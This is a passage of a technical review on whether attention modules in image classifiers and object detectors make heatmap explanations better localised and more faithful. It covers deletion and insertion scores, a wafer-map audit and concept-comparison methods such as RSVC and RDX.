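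(100 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / 120 = 0.53

The score falls even though nothing changed for the trucks that both detectors found. A fair comparison therefore uses only the objects that both models detect. If the underwater heatmap scores measure overlap, a similar effect could explain part of their drop on the fish dataset, because a detector trained on more photographs may also find more of the difficult fish.

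### When the right evidence lies outside the box

Both versions of the pointing game count everything outside the box as a mistake, but an object's surroundings can be useful evidence for a detector. Kim (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, points out that explanation methods are hard to evaluate because the correct cues for recognising an object are generally ill-defined. Kim therefore built a test from pairs of bird classes where the location of the true cue is known.

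Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, deliberately biased a detector toward a known cue. In 70% of the training images, they placed a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. The detector learned to rely on both the object and the marker. When it detected an aeroplane, Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE highlighted only the marker. SSGrad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that takes positions into account, highlighted almost the entire box. The pointing game would score the SSGrad-CAM++ heatmap higher, although that heatmap hides the detector's bias.

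Yamauchi and colleagues' own method, VX-CODE, identified both cues. It divides the image into patches and adds them to an empty image, choosing at each step the patches that do most to restore the original detection. This can reveal patches that matter mainly in combination with others. In one photograph where a dog was misclassified as a bird, VX-CODE attributed the error to the sky. A heatmap that covered only the dog would have scored better in the pointing game but been less useful for finding the cause.

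The heatmap also depends on whether patches are added or removed. Yamauchi and colleagues used VX-CODE to explain a surfboard detection by DETR, a detector built on self-attention. When VX-CODE added patches, it selected both the board and the surrounding sea. When it removed patches from the complete photograph, it selected only the board. The sea helps restore the detection when little else is visible, but when everything is visible, removing the board weakens the detection more than removing the sea does. The second heatmap would have a higher energy score, though both describe the same detection by the same network.

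Attention could therefore make a detector more accurate by helping it use context, which would lower its localisation score. Self-attention in particular can carry information about the sea into the features at the surfboard's position.

### Heatmaps that highlight unseen regions

A localisation score can also mislead when the heatmap itself is wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an image classifier that could not use the bottom of the picture and checked whether heatmaps highlighted that area anyway.

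One experiment used a version of VGG16 in which all connections from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature map were permanently set to zero. The upper 5 rows still received some information from the pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) had no influence on the output. The network remained a realistic classifier, with the correct class among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

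The team then tested it on images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. They made 100 of these images by joining photographs and another 100 with an image generator. To measure how much of each heatmap fell on the unseen part, they squared the heatmap's values, added them up over that part, took the square root and divided it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. The table gives three of their results, multiplied by 100, and the value for a uniform heatmap, which follows from the formula:

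| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform heatmap | 49.1 | 49.1 |

The correct value is 0. Eigen-CAM, the method behind the YOLOSA heatmaps, did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap. It uses only the activations, so its heatmaps can highlight activations that later layers ignore. Grad-CAM does use the later layers, but it averages the gradients across the image, so a channel that matters at the top also appears wherever it is active at the bottom.

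HiResCAM avoids this by skipping the averaging, as FullGrad-CAM does. However, its heatmaps left out areas that did influence the output. They were zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for Grad-CAM on an untrained network. This network has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by ReLU, pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature map. If the remaining weights are random, with standard deviation τ, the expected value of the heatmap at any position is at least

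((V − 20) / √V) × √(h′w′ / 16π) × (τ² / hw) × ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature map, h′ and w′ are its height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the image patch at that position. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the unseen half.

The proof is weaker evidence about trained networks than the experiment is, because it assumes random weights. With random weights, the weighted sum of the channels is equally likely to be positive or negative. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative values, so the average has to be positive. The proof shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents it from highlighting a region the network doesn't use, and the experiment shows that this also happens after training.

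An attention module could remove such false highlights without changing the evidence behind the output. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 on the truck and 2 on the road, and the score uses only the truck's position, with a weight of 1, so the score is 3. The gradients are 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to get a channel weight of 0.5. The heatmap is then (1.5, 1.0), with 60% of it on the truck. Now suppose a spatial gate multiplies the truck's activation by 1 and the road's by 0.1, and the heatmap is computed after the gate. The activations are (3, 0.2) and the heatmap is (1.5, 0.1), with 94% on the truck. The heatmap is much tighter, but the score is still 3 and comes entirely from the truck, as before.

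This kind of error is probably more common in detectors, because the score of one box usually depends on only a small part of the grid. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested classifiers, so their percentages don't measure the error in a YOLO model.

### What would count as evidence

Attention may still make some detectors rely more on the object. A comparison of heatmaps could support this if it covered a whole test set, used only objects that both detectors find, and computed the heatmaps at equivalent layers. It would also need to train each detector with several random seeds, since training runs differ by chance.

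Suppose five detectors trained without the attention module have average energy scores between 0.55 and 0.59, and five trained with it have scores between 0.66 and 0.70. If the module made no difference, the detectors with attention would have the five highest scores in only one of 252 equally likely arrangements. Neither chance nor selective choice of photographs would then be a good explanation for the gap. The CBAM user study already used random photographs that both networks classified correctly, so repeating it with several trained networks of each kind would bring it close to this standard.

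Such a result would show that the module consistently changes the heatmaps. It would show that the detector also relies less on the background only if the heatmaps are faithful, which has to be measured separately for the models with and without attention.

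## Are the explanations of models with attention more faithful?

The usual way to measure a heatmap's faithfulness is to remove the parts of the image it marks as important and record how the output changes. Researchers developed such tests to compare explanation methods on the same network. The tests are harder to use for comparing networks with and without an attention module.

### Deletion and insertion scores

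The deletion score starts from the complete image and sets pixels to zero, beginning with those that the heatmap ranks highest. If p(f) is the probability of the predicted class after a fraction f of the pixels is gone, the score is the area under the curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(f) df

A faithful heatmap ranks the decisive pixels first, so deleting pixels in that order makes the probability fall early and leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion score starts from a black image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Some teams reverse the deletion score so that higher is better, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared Grad-CAM with FullGrad-CAM.

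For example, a detector might have a logit of 2 for a truck. Deleting the top quarter of the heatmap lowers the logit to −1, where it stays. The probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and the area under the curve is 0.35. Insertion starts at −1 and reaches 2 after the first quarter, which gives 0.80. Now change only the scale or the level of the detector's logits:

| Detector | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
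|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| All logits multiplied by 3 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 1 added to all logits | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The heatmap ranks the pixels equally well in all three cases. Multiplying the logits makes it look more faithful on both scores, while adding 1 makes it look less faithful on one score and more faithful on the other. This is one reason Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, consider such scores unsuitable for comparing models. The scores depend on calibration, which is how a network's confidence relates to its chance of being right, and an attention module can easily change calibration.

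Their other objection is that an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the network may have lost the decisive evidence, or it may handle black patches badly. Networks can differ in how well they handle such images. Deleting pixels also changes the gates of an attention module, as the masks in D-RISE do.

Deleting pixels in random order is a useful baseline, because a good heatmap should at least beat chance on its own network. But Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, report that common scores fail to separate some advanced explanation methods from random heatmaps. They attribute this to cumulative deletion. The test removes the least important tenth of the pixels only after the other nine tenths are gone, so it never measures how much that tenth matters in an otherwise complete image.

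Their alternative, SaCo, deletes each group of pixels separately and compares every pair of groups. The difference between the two heatmap values counts as positive if deleting the group with the higher value has the larger effect, and as negative otherwise. For example, three groups might have heatmap values of 6, 3 and 1, and deleting them might lower the probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute +3, +5 and −2, so the score is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. The score would be 1 if the effects followed the same order as the heatmap values.

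Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four common scores to ten explanation methods on three vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on self-attention. SaCo's ranking of the images had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.22 with the rankings by the common scores, compared with an average of 0.48 among the common scores themselves. A claim that one heatmap is "more faithful" than another can therefore depend on which score the team chose.

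### An audit on wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) measures deletion and insertion scores for four families of image classifier, one of which has CBAM. The classifiers sort wafer maps, small diagrams showing which chips on a silicon wafer failed, into nine classes such as "Center", "Edge-Ring" and "Scratch". The team trained each classifier with three seeds and tested its explanations on 198 maps per seed.

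They paired each classifier with the explanation method that suited it best, using Grad-CAM for ResNet18 with CBAM, DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network without attention, while Swin-Tiny uses self-attention within small windows but still produces ordinary feature maps. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer in which every image patch can exchange information with every other, they used Attention Rollout. ViT-Tiny makes its prediction from an extra "class token" that collects information from the patches. Attention Rollout multiplies the self-attention weights of all twelve layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to this token.

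The audit tests what Jia and colleagues call the native-readout hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an explanation scores better if its method directly reads the operations that the network uses to reach its decision. Rollout reads the attention weights that route information through ViT-Tiny, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance indirectly from gradients. Averaged over the three seeds, the results were:

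| Classifier | Method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.799 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.318 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.015 |

Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight. The last column is the rank correlation between a heatmap and the failed chips, so it measures localisation rather than faithfulness. ViT-Tiny had by far the best deletion score although it was the least accurate classifier. The four families ranked in the same order when the team used only the 140 maps that all four classified correctly.

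The classifier with CBAM did little better than DenseNet121, the one without attention. Its deletion score was 0.030 lower on average and lower in six of the nine classes. The three seeds scored 0.486, 0.512 and 0.485 with CBAM, against 0.544, 0.514 and 0.519 for DenseNet121, so the worst CBAM network and the best DenseNet were almost equal.

Neither set of Grad-CAM heatmaps shows much about where the defects are. After the team removed the wafer from the background, the CBAM classifier's heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and DenseNet121's usually showed one in a lower corner. Jia and colleagues call the mean correlations of 0.037 and 0.015 statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they compare them with the spread between individual maps (0.105 and 0.126). Each mean covers 594 maps and is much more certain than that spread suggests,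 so the small positive correlations may be real, though they are far too small to help anyone find a defect.

Low resolution may partly explain the corner blobs. The wafer maps measure only 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin-Tiny's last feature map has just 2 by 2 cells. A standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 also shrinks each side of its input by a factor of 32, so these models' heatmaps had only four cells too, unless the team changed this. A four-cell heatmap can highlight a corner but is too coarse to show the shape of a ring or a scratch.

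Jia and colleagues then ran several controls on one trained network per family. They deleted pixels in random order, replaced each network's own explanation method with RISE, and repeated the original test with blurred instead of blackened pixels. These are the deletion scores:

| Classifier | Own method | Random order | RISE | Own method, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
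| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM was barely better than random order for the CBAM classifier and slightly worse for DenseNet121. With RISE, the gap between the best and the worst classifier shrank from 0.32 to 0.04. All four networks therefore depend on a fairly small set of pixels, which RISE found and Grad-CAM mostly missed. The large gap in the first column comes from the explanation methods, not from what the networks learned. RISE may have an advantage here because it also makes its heatmaps by blacking out parts of the image.

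Blurring pixels instead of blacking them out changed the order completely. The CBAM classifier now had the best score, and ViT-Tiny had almost the worst. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves part of it visible, so marking the defect exactly does little to improve a heatmap's score. Black is also a natural replacement on wafer maps, where zero is the background value. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to the combination of model, explanation method and way of deleting pixels that was tested. Someone who tested only with blurred pixels could therefore report that CBAM made the explanations the most faithful, which the results with black pixels would not support.

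The team also tried the four families on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects, training one classifier per family from ImageNet weights. The CBAM classifier had the best deletion score with its own method, 0.413 against 0.671 for DenseNet121, but the worst insertion score, 0.846 against 0.944. It may simply lose confidence quickly on any damaged image, which would lower both curves, improving the deletion score and worsening the insertion score. RISE gave worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM on this dataset, 0.886 for the CBAM classifier and 0.938 for DenseNet121, so it did not do as well here as it did on wafer maps.

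The audit can't isolate the effect of CBAM because it doesn't compare ResNet18 with CBAM to a plain ResNet18. DenseNet121 has no attention module, but it differs from ResNet18 in depth, number of parameters and the connections between layers. Any of these could explain the small differences between the two models' results, or hide a larger effect of CBAM.

### A score for comparing different networks

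Hesse and colleagues designed a score that avoids both problems with deletion. They divide an image into 16 patches and delete one patch at a time. For each patch m, they record the sum of the heatmap's values, a_m, and the drop in the logit of the correct class, d_m. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation r between the two lists, averaged over N images:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ_n r(a, d)

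The rank correlation r is 1 if the heatmap ranks the patches in the same order as the drops, and about 0 if its order is random. For example, four patches might have heatmap sums of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and drops of 2.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The heatmap swaps the second and third patches, so r = 0.8. Multiplying all logits by 3 triples the drops, and adding 1 to all logits leaves them unchanged. Neither changes the order, so r is still 0.8.

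Hesse and colleagues make images with a missing patch familiar to the network by fine-tuning it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with one random patch missing from half of the images. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its accuracy when the most damaging patch was missing from 41.9% to 54.0%. The drawback is that the explanations then apply to the fine-tuned network instead of the original. The two seem similar, since their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

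Fine-tuning also changed which explanation method scored highest. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and the best version of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph, scored 0.261. On the fine-tuned network, Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.255. RISE, which did well on the wafer maps, scored only 0.131.

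These values are low, as even the best heatmaps ordered the patches only somewhat better than chance. By comparison, BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small image patches, reached 0.797 with its built-in explanation. Its design probably helps, because deleting one patch hardly affects how it evaluates the others.

Hesse and colleagues then varied the design of the network and computed the score for many explanation methods:

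| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| ResNet with more layers, from 18 to 152 | Lower |
| Wider ResNet-50 | Lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | Higher for all methods |
| Bias terms also removed | Higher for almost all methods |
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, instead of ResNet-50 | Lower |

More accurate networks generally had lower scores. Depth, batch normalisation and bias terms had the same effects in VGG networks as in ResNets.

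The study didn't test squeeze-and-excitation or CBAM, so any conclusion about them is an inference. There are two reasons to expect these modules to lower the score. First, they add layers and parameters, and ResNets with more of these tended to score lower. Second, their channel gates depend on the whole image, so deleting the sky from a picture of a truck can change how strongly the network uses the truck's features. A heatmap that assigns one number to each patch cannot describe this dependence well.

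But squeeze-and-excitation adds only a few small layers, a much smaller change than going from 18 layers to 152. The low score of ViT-B/16 is also inconclusive, because a vision transformer differs from ResNet-50 in much more than self-attention. Comparing ResNet-50 with and without squeeze-and-excitation would test the inference directly, but would need several independently trained networks of each kind. Hesse and colleagues found almost identical scores for five seeds, but those networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the fine-tuning.

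### Can the module's own weights serve as the explanation?

Some researchers prefer to skip the separate explanation method and display the weights that the attention module computes. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, built an image classifier for this purpose. It has an extra branch that learns to predict the class from the feature maps. The branch also combines its feature maps into a single map M with values between 0 and 1. The rest of the network then receives the original features g multiplied by

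1 + M

The same map serves as a spatial gate and as the heatmap shown to the user. It needs no backward pass or rule for dividing relevance, and the network uses the same values that the user sees. The branch also reduced error, from 22.19% to 21.37% for a ResNet on ImageNet and from 24.14% to 22.82% for ResNet110 on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

Better accuracy doesn't make the map faithful, however. The gate M determines how much the module scales a feature, but the effect on the output also depends on the feature itself and on the later layers. If a feature is 1 on the truck and 3 on the road, and M is 0.9 on the truck and 0.1 on the road, the map is nine times as bright on the truck. Multiplying each feature by 1 + M gives 1.9 on the truck and 3.3 on the road. If the next layer weights both equally, the road still contributes more.

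All of a model's outputs also share a single attention map. Fukui and colleagues addressed this in networks that perform several tasks at once by giving each task its own map. In a detector, one spatial gate affects all the boxes, so it can't show why the detector found a particular truck.

The main objection to reading attention weights as explanations comes from research on language. According to Jia and colleagues, *Attention Is Not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that attention weights in recurrent networks often don't reflect the underlying decision. In the dispute that followed, as Wu and colleagues describe it, critics assumed that good attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients. Defenders proposed different tests and argued that attention can be interpreted in certain circumstances. Much of this work concerns softmax weights, which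 always add up to 1, unlike CBAM's gates, so the results don't automatically apply to CBAM.

The wafer-map audit provides some support for reading self-attention weights. On ViT-Tiny, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), far better than random. The weights of the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining all twelve layers helped. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same network, about the same as random order. The team takes this as evidence that reading the weights directly makes the difference.

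That last comparison may be unfair to Grad-CAM. The paper's only example of a ViT-Tiny Grad-CAM heatmap is blank, and a blank heatmap ranks the pixels arbitrarily. A blank heatmap would be expected if the team applied Grad-CAM to the output of the last layer. The classifier uses only the class token from that output, so the gradients at all the patches are zero.

On the product photographs, Rollout was the least faithful of the four native methods on the deletion test, scoring 0.770. The last layer alone was worse, at 0.857, while RISE scored 0.656 on the same network. Yet Rollout's heatmaps overlapped the true defects more than those of any other classifier. Wu and colleagues found that explanations based on attention weights became markedly more faithful when the method combined several layers and also used gradients. Gradients help because they contain information about what the later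 layers do with the features.

The audit gives only one example for CBAM itself. On a wafer with a cluster of failed chips in the centre, the Grad-CAM heatmap was almost uniformly dark. The spatial gates of the second and third CBAM modules showed coarse patterns by quadrant and didn't outline the cluster. Jia and colleagues computed no faithfulness score for the gates, so the gates could still reflect what the classifier used. One wafer is also too few to judge whether the gates usually miss the defect.

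### When training improves localisation

A network can also learn to produce heatmaps that fit the object better if its training objective rewards this. Experiments that train networks this way don't add an attention module, but they test whether better localisation means better faithfulness, as many claims about attention assume.

In one case, both the heatmaps' overlap with the object and their faithfulness scores improved. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained six types of image classifier with an extra objective that raised Grad-CAM's values inside the object's outline and lowered them outside. They compared these networks with others trained using rough outlines from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For ResNet-18 on photographs of cats and dogs, the overlap between heatmap and object was 67.1% with the true outlines and 2.5% with the rough ones. Across all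 networks and datasets, the true outlines gave a deletion score 39% lower and an insertion score 35.3% higher, both of which indicate greater faithfulness. They report similar trends when comparing against networks trained without any such objective.

We would expect this pattern if the heatmaps had become more faithful, but larger logits can also produce it. In the truck example, multiplying the logits by 3 improved both scores. Deleting pixels in random order for each network would help separate the two explanations.

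Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a case where localisation improved but faithfulness did not clearly improve. They trained two versions of ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, one with ordinary training and one with an additional objective called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). CGC rewards the network when an image's heatmap changes with the image, for example by flipping when the image is flipped, and when that heatmap differs from those of other images. They did not use outlines of the tumours to train either version.

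The team divided the patients into five groups and used each group once for testing. The average results were:

| | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
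| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localisation improved for all three types of tumour, but the faithfulness results were mixed. CGC scored better on insertion, ordinary training scored better on deletion, and there was no difference on IROF, a deletion test that removes whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

The differences of 0.05 are also no larger than the variation between the five test groups (0.06 to 0.07). The insertion and deletion curves were both higher with CGC, as they were in the truck example when we added 1 to all logits. CGC may therefore have made the network more confident on damaged images without making its heatmaps any more or less faithful. The experiment used one dataset, one architecture and one seed, so Akter and colleagues don't claim that CGC generally has this effect.

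In their dataset, a faithful heatmap wouldn't necessarily highlight the tumour. Earlier work that Akter and colleagues cite found that a classifier can predict the tumour type from the rest of the image, partly because the choice of slice differs between types. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7% of images with ordinary training and 13% with CGC. If the networks recognise these tumours mainly by their surroundings, moving the heatmap onto the tumour would make it less faithful.

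## Does attention change the concepts a model learns and uses?

Adding an attention module can change the concepts behind a detection even if the heatmap stays the same. The new detector may encode a concept the old one lacked, or it may encode the same concepts but rely on them to a different degree.

Suppose three concepts account for all the relevance behind the detection of a car:

| | Wheel | Window | Road |
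|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| With attention | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Both detectors use the same three concepts, but in the one with attention, 15 percentage points of relevance have moved from the road to the wheel. Wheels already had the largest share without attention, so the detector's ability to recognise them did not come from attention.

Adding up each concept's relevance, as in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, gives such shares. However, shares don't show the size of the score. If the car's score rises from 2 to 4 and the window's relevance from 0.7 to 1.4, the window's share stays at 35%. Equal shares also don't prove that the concepts are the same. The old detector's "wheel" channel might respond to both wheels and round traffic signs, and the new one's only to wheels. In a photograph without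 signs, both could have a share of 40%.

A channel's activation shows whether its pattern occurs in the image, while its relevance shows whether the pattern contributed to a particular detection. This helps explain why activations gave the least faithful rankings in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. Comparing activations before and after adding attention is therefore not enough to show that the detector uses a concept more.

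The difference between what a detector encodes and what it uses is clearest if an engineer freezes the backbone and trains only a new attention module and the layers after it. The backbone then encodes exactly what it did before, so any change in the relevance of its channels is a change in how the detector uses them. When all the weights can change, encoding and use can change together.

### Matching concepts between two networks

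One can't match concepts between two detectors by channel number, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. Swapping channels 37 and 112, along with the filters that produce them and the weights applied to them, doesn't change the function the network computes. The random initial weights largely determine which order results from training. Subtracting the relevance of channel 37 in the old detector from that of channel 37 in the new one might therefore compare a channel that responds to wheels with one that responds to sky.

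To match concepts, one shows both networks the same images and looks for similar patterns of response. For example, three channels might have these activations on five image patches:

| Patch | Old detector, channel 37 | New detector, channel 37 | New detector, channel 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bicycle wheel | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Cloud | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Steering wheel | 1 | 0 | 2 |

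The old channel 37 has a correlation of −0.76 with the new channel 37 and 0.99 with the new channel 112, so channel 112 is the match. Its activations are about twice as large, but scale doesn't affect correlation. If both detectors started from the same pretrained weights, many channels may have kept the same index, and the same calculation would show this.

Matching channels one to one underestimates how much two networks share when they divide up the same information differently. Suppose one network has a channel for a dog's ears and another for its snout, while the second network has a single channel that adds the two. On four patches that show ears, a snout, both and neither, the combined channel's activations might be 1, 1, 2 and 0. Its correlation with either separate channel is only 0.71, even though the two together predict it perfectly.

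### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this problem by predicting each concept from all the channels of the other network. Their method, RSVC, compares two image classifiers one class at a time. For each network, it collects images that the network assigns to the class and cuts each into 16 patches, because a patch is more likely to show a single concept. It enlarges the patches to the network's normal input size and records the activations in one layer. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions. The result is a table A, with one row per patch and one column per channel, which RSVC splits into two smaller tables:

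A ≈ U · W

Each of the ten rows of W is a mixture of channels that serves as a concept. The coefficients in U measure how strongly each patch expresses each concept.

Next, RSVC runs a common set of patches through both networks and fits a linear regression that predicts the second network's coefficients from the first network's activations:

A₁ · W₁→₂ ≈ U₂

A penalty on the weights keeps the number of channels small. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients on new images. A score near 1 means that the first network also encodes the concept as some linear combination of its channels, while a score near 0 means that no such combination reproduces it. RSVC repeats this in the other direction, since each network may have concepts that the other lacks.

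The similarity score measures only what the networks encode, so the team used a version of Integrated Gradients to measure how important each concept was to the networks' output. They also replaced one concept's actual coefficients with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and checked whether the classifier's output changed. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept was important, but even poor predictions of unimportant concepts had no effect on the class scores. A concept can therefore be unique to one network without affecting its decisions.

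A test with a known answer suggests that RSVC can detect a concept that one model uses and another lacks. The team trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on photographs of birds and pasted a small pink square into some of the images. For the first classifier, the square appeared in 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared in half of all images regardless of species, so it didn't help. Both classifiers reached about 34% accuracy. RSVC found a concept for the pink square in the first classifier, and that concept's similarity score from the second was about 0. Two other eider concepts, the black and white plumage and the water in the background, still had high scores.

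Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet shared most of their concepts at least partly, with similarity scores mostly above 0.6. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with the vision transformer ViT-S, and ViT-S with the larger ViT-L. In each comparison, they also found a few important concepts in one network that could not be predicted well from the other. ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, but the prediction from ViT-S reacted too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that ViT-S has no separate feature for the lifting hands. However, the researchers attribute most of the difference in the networks' behaviour to concepts of medium similarity and importance. If attention modules have a similar effect, they should change many concepts a little rather than add a new one.

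The team also varied how they trained a ResNet-18 on the bird photographs and compared each version with the original:

| Change in training | Effect on the last layer's concepts |
|---|---|
| Different seed | Still highly similar |
| No photographs of waterbirds (169 classes) | Slightly more dissimilar concepts |
| Photographs of cars added | Clearly more dissimilar concepts in both networks |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | The most dissimilar concepts |

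Leaving out the waterbirds lowered accuracy on the full dataset from 34% to 25%, even after the team retrained the final layer on all the birds, but the concepts hardly changed. Because accuracy can change without a similar change in concepts, a rise in a detector's mAP isn't enough to infer that it has learned new ones.

An RSVC score is hard to interpret without a comparison between seeds. Two copies of DINO, a pretrained vision transformer, had an average similarity of 0.89 after fine-tuning on birds with different seeds. DINO and MAE, a transformer of the same size with a different kind of pretraining, scored 0.80. If a detector with CBAM had a similarity of 0.89 to its baseline, the module might have changed the model's concepts no more than a new seed would. The number of apparently new concepts also depends on how many concepts RSVC extracts. Extracting more than ten disproportionately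 increased the number of dissimilar concepts.

### Searching for the differences directly

Extracting concepts separately from two similar networks often produces nearly identical lists. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) shows this with a small network that learned to distinguish handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. The paper compares the network after one pass through the training data, when it was 94% accurate, with the same network after five passes, when it was 98% accurate. A standard concept-extraction method gave practically identical example images for both, because it displays the images that express each concept most strongly. Those tend to be easy examples, whereas the two versions of the network differed on digits written in unusual styles.

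The same could happen when someone compares detectors by looking at example images for their channels. Two "ladder" channels might have the same nine best examples but respond differently to folded or half-hidden ladders.

The team's alternative, RDX, looks for images that one network places close together and the other doesn't. It runs the same images through both networks and, for each image, ranks all the others by the distance between their activations. Using ranks instead of distances makes the two networks comparable even if one has larger activations. Let a be the rank of one image relative to another in network A, and b the rank in network B. RDX computes

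G = tanh(γ × (a − b) / min(a, b))

The division gives more weight to images that at least one network ranks as similar. For example, one pair might rank 1st (nearest neighbour) in A and 101st in B, and another 500th in A and 600th in B. Both differ by 100 places, but with γ = 0.1 the first pair gets −1.00 and the second −0.02.

RDX then groups images whose pairs have strongly negative values, meaning that the images are close together in A but not in B. From each group, it selects a small grid of images for a person to inspect. The grid itself is the concept, so the images don't have to stand in for a hidden direction that they might represent badly. For the digits, these grids contained 3s, 5s and 8s that the model confused in its early state but kept apart in its later one.

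In a test on bird photographs, the team represented each image by 112 scores for concepts such as the colour and pattern of different body parts, and then deleted the score for spotted wings. An RDX grid showed that the reduced representation mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the complete one grouped the birds with spotted wings together. The standard method gave indistinguishable grids that were unrelated to the spots.

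RDX also did better than the standard methods in a numerical evaluation that counted how many pairs of images in a grid were closer together in one network than in the other. This comparison favours RDX, which chooses its images using the same ranked distances, so the tests with known differences are more convincing.

RDX doesn't use the networks' outputs, so it can't show whether a difference affects a decision. In a comparison of CLIP with a version fine-tuned on plants and animals, only some of the differences RDX found among maple trees corresponded to differences in classification. RDX also has trouble with gradual properties such as roundness, which it would have to split into several grids.

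### What detector features would require

Both methods were designed for networks that represent an image or a patch by a single list of numbers. A detector's layer has one list for every grid cell, and an image may contain several objects. The obvious solution is to average the lists from the cells inside each object's box, using the same boxes for both detectors. This gives one list per object, but the average is coarse for small objects. In a 640 by 640 pixel image with a 20 by 20 grid, a distant truck 32 pixels wide is only one cell wide.

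RSVC's use of enlarged patches is a further difficulty. Its classifiers were trained on randomly cropped images, so the patches resembled their training data. A detector trained on whole street scenes may rarely have processed an image filled by a wheel. Taking the activations from the original photograph would avoid this, but each list of activations would then mix several concepts. RSVC's usual factorisation also requires non-negative activations, whereas SiLU, common in YOLO models, produces small negative values. For vision transformers, RSVC already uses a variant that allows negative values.

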